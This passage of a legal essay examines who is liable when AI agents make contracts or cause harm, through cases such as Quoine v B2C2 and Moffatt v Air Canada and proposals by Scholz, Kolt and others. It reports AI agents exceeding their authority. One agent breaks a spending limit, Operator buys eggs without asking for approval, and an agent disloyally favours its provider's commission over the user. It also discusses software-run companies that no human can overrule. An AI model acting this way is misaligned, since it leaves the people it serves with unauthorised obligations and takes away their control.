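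Bayern extends the principle to limited liability companies, or LLCs. American law lets the owners of an LLC arrange its internal affairs largely as they like. The founder could sign an operating agreement under which the company takes whatever legal actions a particular program determines, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. The uniform act on LLCs allows a company to exist without members for 90 days, which covers events such as the death of a sole owner. Bayern argues that this limit is only a default rule that the founder can waive. If he is right, the program would control a legal person indefinitely, and no human could overrule it.

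Kurki takes no position on whether Bayern is right about the law. Powell welcomes Bayern's method as an indirect route to personhood in case courts refuse to recognise autonomous systems directly, but notes that it depends on each state's LLC statute, which the legislature can amend.

In a more conventional version, the company still has an owner. A bank could set up a subsidiary, let software run it, and risk only the money it had put in. Kurki compares this to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a master allowed a slave to trade with. The master was liable to the slave's creditors only up to the value of the fund, and could take it back at any time. Kurki therefore regards the subsidiary as an extension of the bank's legal personality. He thinks a company without members would make the software a legal person, because nobody could revoke the arrangement. But he adds that it would probably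 be a moral error to keep legally protecting software that had begun to use its company in ways harmful to everyone.

Both versions conflict with Scholz's aim of making the company that benefits from the software responsible for it. She could treat the software as the subsidiary's constructive agent, but the subsidiary might have little money, and limited liability would protect the bank that designed the arrangement. In a company without members, no human could learn of a deal and decide to accept it, so ratification in the ordinary sense would be impossible.

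The economist Shruti Rajagopalan makes a related historical objection in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have held legal personality, but they have always acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents, and that the real problem is enforcement. A company with no members, run by software, would have no such officeholders.

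### Refusing to enforce the contracts

James Toomey, who teaches contracts at the University of Iowa, questions whether the law should enforce some of these contracts. In *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts* (2026), he uses language models to attack the idea that contracts depend only on outward signs of agreement. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies* (2026) summarises the central example, in which one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts. To a reasonable observer this looks like a deal, so a strictly objective theory would require the state to enforce it. Toomey thinks that result is absurd and concludes that the strict theory is wrong.

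Toomey gives two reasons for finding it absurd. First, the models' words may not mean anything, because neither model is trying to communicate, any more than clouds that happen to form a sentence are. Second, the usual justifications for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who relied on a promise, all refer to what people think and want. Toomey prefers Lawrence Solan's view that courts look at outward signs because they are good evidence of what people really agreed to. On this view, when a man signs away his farm and later says he was joking, courts hold him to the sale because his account is self-serving, not because his intentions are irrelevant.

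Toomey accepts some contracts that involve software. If two people agree to be bound by a model's output, a court can enforce their agreement, and he thinks algorithmic trading can be handled this way. This is close to Bayern's principle and, like it, is weak when there was no earlier agreement.

Hoffman, also a contracts scholar, largely accepts the theory but thinks the example is too easy. He expects disputes involving companies that "authorized the agent but not the transaction". He imagines a purchasing agent that completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause requiring its company to cover suppliers' losses. On Monday the company's staff accept the goods and pay the invoices. There are people on both sides, and the suppliers have relied on the orders, but nobody at the company knew about the clause.

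Hoffman argues that Toomey pays too little attention to UETA, which Hoffman reads as attributing all of the software's actions to its deployer. That reading goes somewhat beyond the Act's text, but the Act does rule out the argument that a contract fails simply because no human was involved.

His practical objection is harder to answer. If companies could escape contracts by saying their software had made them, they would use software more aggressively and disclaim more of what it did. Scholz would agree. She shares Toomey's doubt that the company has really agreed to the terms, but would hold it responsible anyway for policy reasons. Toomey would have to show why policy reasons alone cannot justify enforcement.

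Hoffman's weekend example also raises a difficulty for Scholz, because ratification requires knowledge. Hoffman thinks the company would probably have ratified the clause by keeping the goods, and that pleading ignorance would look like wilful blindness. But staff who know that timber has arrived do not necessarily know what the contract says, and the company's ignorance should count against it only if it had some reason to check.

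### What lawmakers have done about personhood

The most prominent official proposal for personhood came from the European Parliament, which in 2017 asked the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots in the long run. As Kurki quotes the proposal, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties, including by making contracts. The proposal was one of several options for the Commission to study and had no legal force.

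In *Apples, oranges, robots*, Pagallo writes that the resolution revived an old scholarly debate and made it ideological. The Parliament changed course in October 2020, when it adopted recommendations on civil liability that stated AI systems did not need legal personality and placed liability on the people and companies operating them.

Some American states have gone further and prohibited AI personhood. In 2022, Idaho passed a law against granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects or parts of the natural environment. In 2024, Utah barred governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a California statute prevents defendants from arguing that AI autonomously caused the harm at issue. That rule concerns harm rather than the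 formation of contracts, but it reflects the same reluctance to let companies use software to avoid their obligations.

Scholars have given legislatures little reason to reconsider. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) divides the arguments for personhood into instrumental ones, such as accountability and administrative efficiency, and inherent ones, based on moral worth and autonomy. He finds neither kind sufficient yet.

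Laws like Idaho's and Utah's rule out Powell's direct recognition of autonomous systems and both kinds of personality that Chopra and White describe. They still allow Scholz's proposal, because a constructive agent is not a person. Their effect on Bayern's company without members is less certain, because a court that enforced the company's contracts would be recognising an LLC, which is already a legal person, even if software made all its decisions.

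## Who answers when an AI agent makes a bad deal or causes harm

A retailer tells its AI agent to buy up to 5,000 storage boxes at no more than $6 each, so the order should cost at most $30,000. The AI agent agrees to buy 20,000 boxes at $9 each, for $180,000. Nobody at the retailer knows about the order until the supplier's confirmation arrives.

Suppose the boxes are worth $6 each on the open market, and the retailer never told the supplier about its limits. If the retailer refuses delivery, the supplier can sell the boxes elsewhere for $120,000, which is $60,000 less than the contract price. Under American sales law, a buyer in breach generally owes the supplier that difference. Whether the retailer is in breach depends on how a court treats the AI agent.

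| How a court treats the AI agent | If the retailer refuses the boxes on Monday | If the retailer learns the terms and keeps the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| As the retailer's tool | It owes $60,000 | It owes $180,000 |
| As a constructive agent that binds the retailer only by authorisation or ratification | It owes nothing | It owes $180,000 |
| As an agent with apparent authority to place the order | It owes $60,000 | It owes $180,000 |
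| As a legal person with no assets and no authority to place the order | It owes nothing, and the software cannot pay the supplier's loss | It owes $180,000 |
| There is no contract at all | It owes nothing | It owes what the boxes are worth, about $120,000 |

The second row applies the ratification test from Scholz's 2017 article. The example extends her proposal to present-day AI agents, which she was not writing about, but a purchase by one business from another is the kind of deal she had in mind. The AI agent broke an express limit, so it had no actual authority. The retailer can still adopt the order, but it cannot keep 5,000 boxes at $6 and send back the rest because, under the Restatement, a principal cannot ratify only part of a transaction.

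The last row shows what would happen if a court accepted Toomey's doubts about contracts between machines in this case. A retailer that kept the boxes would have to pay for the benefit it received, but at the market price.

### Deals that nobody authorised

The second row lets the retailer choose which unauthorized deals to keep. Suppose in the same week its AI agent also breaks its limits by ordering 20,000 lamps at $9, and the lamps turn out to be worth $12. The retailer could ratify the lamp order, gain $60,000, and disown the boxes. Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, warn that if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disavow the rest, other businesses could never rely on an agent, and principals would lose most of the benefit of having one.

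The rules on ratification limit this a little. The lamp supplier may withdraw before the retailer ratifies, and the retailer cannot ratify if circumstances have changed so much that holding the supplier to the deal would be unfair. But a supplier that believes it has a firm order has no reason to withdraw.

Apparent authority gives the supplier a stronger argument. A retailer that gives its AI agent a company account and lets it order through the supplier's website has arguably told the supplier that orders from that account are authorized. A private limit of $6 would then not matter. The retailer would have a better defence if it had never ordered more than 5,000 boxes before and the supplier knew that $9 was 50% above the going price. That seems fair, because a supplier with reason to doubt such an order can telephone and ask.

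Scholz later remarks that businesses are "strictly liable" for their algorithms' contracts. That rule would take away the retailer's choice and most of the difference between a constructive agent and a tool. Apparent authority is the better way to fix her proposal, because it protects a supplier who relied on appearances but not one who ignored a warning.

Scholz's simplest suggestion was to have a person approve each transaction. This would have stopped the order for boxes, but a retailer that has to read every order saves little work by using the software. Kolt (2026), who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to monitor, and that some of their business decisions are hard to evaluate even afterwards. Kolt concludes that human oversight is not an adequate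 solution on its own.

The retailer could authorise orders within its limits in advance and require a person's approval for anything larger. Actual authority would then cover the routine orders, and a buyer would see the $180,000 order before it went out. This works well for purchases with a known price range, but less well for the black box algorithms that most concern Scholz, because nobody could have described their deals beforehand.

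Approval steps can also fail. OpenAI designed Operator, a web-browsing AI agent, to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action. Desai and Riedl cite a *Washington Post* reporter who said Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery and tax, without asking.

Desai and Riedl put more trust in the systems that surround an online purchase. In one of their examples, a historian asks an AI agent for a rare book without setting a maximum price. The AI agent finds a copy that two competing pricing programs have driven up to $24 million and tries to buy it. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's credit limit. Buyers can also set spending alerts and dispute a charge afterwards.

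These protections suit a shopper with a credit card better than the retailer. Businesses often buy on account and pay weeks later, so the retailer might owe $180,000 before any bank checked the purchase. Preventing the order would require building the limit into the ordering system, where the AI agent could not override it.

An American appeals court could settle much of this by deciding whether a buyer can use undisclosed limits as a defence when its AI agent exceeds them. State legislatures could do the same by amending UETA, for example to make an AI agent's order binding unless the other side had reason to know it was unauthorised. Until then, the most useful evidence will be earlier orders between the two companies and records of when the retailer's staff first read the confirmation.

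### Whose knowledge counts

The supplier might have noticed that the order was odd, but if its own software accepted the order, no person there noticed anything. The leading case on this problem is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017, a maintenance mistake by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data, and most of the usual orders disappeared. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the program lacked market data. The exchange's software was automatically closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it bought ether for them at B2C2's price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

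Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. But programs had made the trades, and nobody at B2C2 was watching.

The court held by four to one that the relevant knowledge was that of the person who programmed B2C2's software. It considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. The programs were deterministic, meaning they always produced the same output from the same input, so the majority thought it reasonable to rely on the programmer's knowledge. He had not expected anyone to trade at the fallback price by mistake and had not set it to exploit such a mistake. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

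Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have allowed the trades to be undone.

Scholz's proposal, which predates the judgment, is closer to the dissent because it compares the software with a human agent. A human trader who sold ether at 250 times the market price would have known that the buyer had made a mistake. On that reading, treating the software as a constructive agent would have helped Quoine escape the contracts, so the proposal can be used to defeat a contract as well as to support one.

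The majority's approach is harder to apply to software that learns. A court could ask B2C2's programmer why he typed in the number 10, but nobody typed $9 into the retailer's AI agent. One company may have trained the underlying model, another may have turned it into a purchasing product, and the retailer may have written the instructions. Perhaps none of them considered box prices above $6.

Looking inside the software may not help much either. Kolt describes what an AI agent "knows", and whether it reports this accurately, as an open scientific question. A model may write out its reasoning before it acts, but Kolt cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect what led to the output. A log entry showing that the AI agent flagged the price as abnormal and went ahead is good evidence that the information was available to the retailer, but the lack of such an entry is much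 weaker evidence that it was not.

Mance's test avoids most of these difficulties because it depends on what a reasonable person would have understood from the circumstances. American law is already close to this approach, since a court may release a party from a contract if the other side had reason to know of its mistake. The drawback is that a fast trader cannot be sure a profitable deal will stand, because a judge may later find the price too good to be true.

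A ruling on a contract made by a learning model would show whether courts will keep examining what the programmer knew or adopt a test like Mance's. Singapore's decision does not bind American courts or help a regulator prove that a company intended to deceive.

### When several companies shape the AI agent's conduct

Scholz's 2017 article considers one company using one algorithm, but the retailer probably did not build its AI agent. Suppose it rents the agent from a software company, which built the product on another developer's model and earns a commission whenever the agent buys from this supplier. The order for 20,000 boxes may then have resulted from the software company's instructions.

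Desai and Riedl give a similar example. A shopper asks an AI agent for a record player under $450. Another seller has the same model for $300, but the agent buys one for $350 because its provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. The agent stays within the shopper's limit, but a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

The design of current models makes such conflicts possible. Desai and Riedl examine the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, which rank the platform's instructions first, those of the business building on the model second, and the user's third. The user may never see the higher-ranked instructions. Desai and Riedl conclude that an AI agent that follows a business's instructions over its customer's would legally be that business's agent.

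This conclusion combines two separate questions. The first is who must pay the supplier for the boxes. The AI agent ordered them in the retailer's name and through the retailer's account, so the retailer is the obvious principal, whoever else influenced the choice. The second is who must compensate the retailer for a disloyal purchase, and the obvious target is the software company. The answers affect each other only if the supplier knew about the conflict of interest. A supplier that paid for favourable treatment can hardly claim it reasonably believed the AI agent was acting for the retailer.

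Kolt uses agency law to identify problems like these, without claiming that it applies directly to software. Under the Restatement, one agent can serve several principals. An agent can also appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in some emergencies. AI agents can likewise create other AI agents to help with a task. If the retailer's AI agent had passed the negotiation to a second agent, a court would have to decide whether the retailer had consented and what information the second agent should have had about the $6 limit.

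Kolt would decide who should be liable by looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The software company knew about the commission and could have removed it. The retailer could have set a firm spending limit. The model's developer may have known little about either, although it may have tested how reliably the model follows instructions. Kolt's approach resembles Scholz's, which prefers to place losses on the least-cost avoider, but it allows a court to divide responsibility among several companies.

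Kolt also warns that, if agency law is applied carelessly, a company might try to reduce its liability by supervising its AI agent less, because a principal's liability for an agent's torts often depends on how much control it has over the agent. Kolt considers the rule that makes principals liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent a better model.

Desai and Riedl object that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals and neglects the third parties who deal with agents. The objection is persuasive in the case of the boxes, because the supplier needs to know whether it has a sale, however the retailer and the software company divide the loss. Desai and Riedl propose training AI agents to be loyal to users and to disclose that they are AI agents. The supplier would then know it was dealing with an AI agent, but it wouldn't know how much the agent could spend unless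 the retailer disclosed that too.

The important evidence in such a dispute would be the AI agent's full instructions and any commission agreements, which the software company holds. The company's terms of service will probably disclaim responsibility for errors. A statute requiring providers of AI agents to act loyally towards their users would give the retailer a clearer claim. Without one, the retailer would have to rely on its contract with the company or on general law against deception.

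### Harm outside contract

Under the contract proposal in Scholz's 2017 article, a company that wants its algorithm's contracts enforced must form the level of intent that also makes it culpable in tort. This is useful for fraud, where intent matters, but does little for someone hurt by carelessness, because negligence does not require intent.

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) shows how a court can deal with an AI's false statement without agency law. While booking a flight after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that a passenger could apply for the reduction after travelling. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

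British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. It awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision does not bind other courts, but its simple reasoning would apply to many chatbots that advise customers.

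Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks ordinary tort law can handle most such cases. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), he argues that AI agents resemble traditional products more than many scholars suppose. He thinks a person harmed by an AI agent they did not choose to use should have a claim against both its developer and its deployer. The developer should make the software reliable and explain its limits. The more the deployer knows about those limits, the more care it should take, but it should not be strictly liable.

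Suppose the retailer's AI agent also answers customers' questions, and it wrongly tells someone that two cleaning products are safe to mix. The fumes injure the customer. The retailer could not have predicted that exact answer, and Kolt doubts that a requirement of foreseeable harm suits such unpredictable software. Herbosch responds to this type of concern by arguing that negligence requires only the general category of harm to be foreseeable. A retailer can easily foresee that bad safety advice may injure customers. The harder question is whether it took reasonable care, for example by testing the AI agent on questions about dangerous products.

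Under Herbosch's approach, the retailer might escape liability if it had tested the AI agent well. But if an employee had carelessly given the same advice at work, the retailer would be liable however well it had trained its staff. A company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing employees with software. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two American law professors whom Kolt quotes, argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care this way. Their principle seems right for advice and services that a customer would otherwise have received from a person.

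The injured customer might also sue the developer under product liability law. Courts have sometimes treated software that provides information as a service rather than a product, but Herbosch expects them to classify AI agents as products. Product liability does not cover purely financial losses, and negligence law often limits recovery for them. The supplier that lost $60,000 on the boxes would therefore be unlikely to recover the money from the model's developer in tort, and its claim against the retailer would still depend on contract law.

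California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It would prevent the retailer from blaming its AI agent for the advice about cleaning products, much as the tribunal prevented Air Canada from blaming its chatbot.

The statute does not make the retailer automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The retailer could blame the developer for a badly tested model, and the developer could blame the retailer for using it to give safety advice. The statute also does not specify whether an unwanted contract counts as a "harm". A supplier suing for the price of the boxes would have little need of the statute anyway, since the retailer's best defence is that it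 never authorised the order.

Courts or legislatures could settle most of the remaining questions with two more decisions. The first is whether a company is liable for its AI agent's mistakes as it is for an employee's, or only for its own carelessness. The second is whether an AI agent counts as a product when its developer supplies it as an online service.
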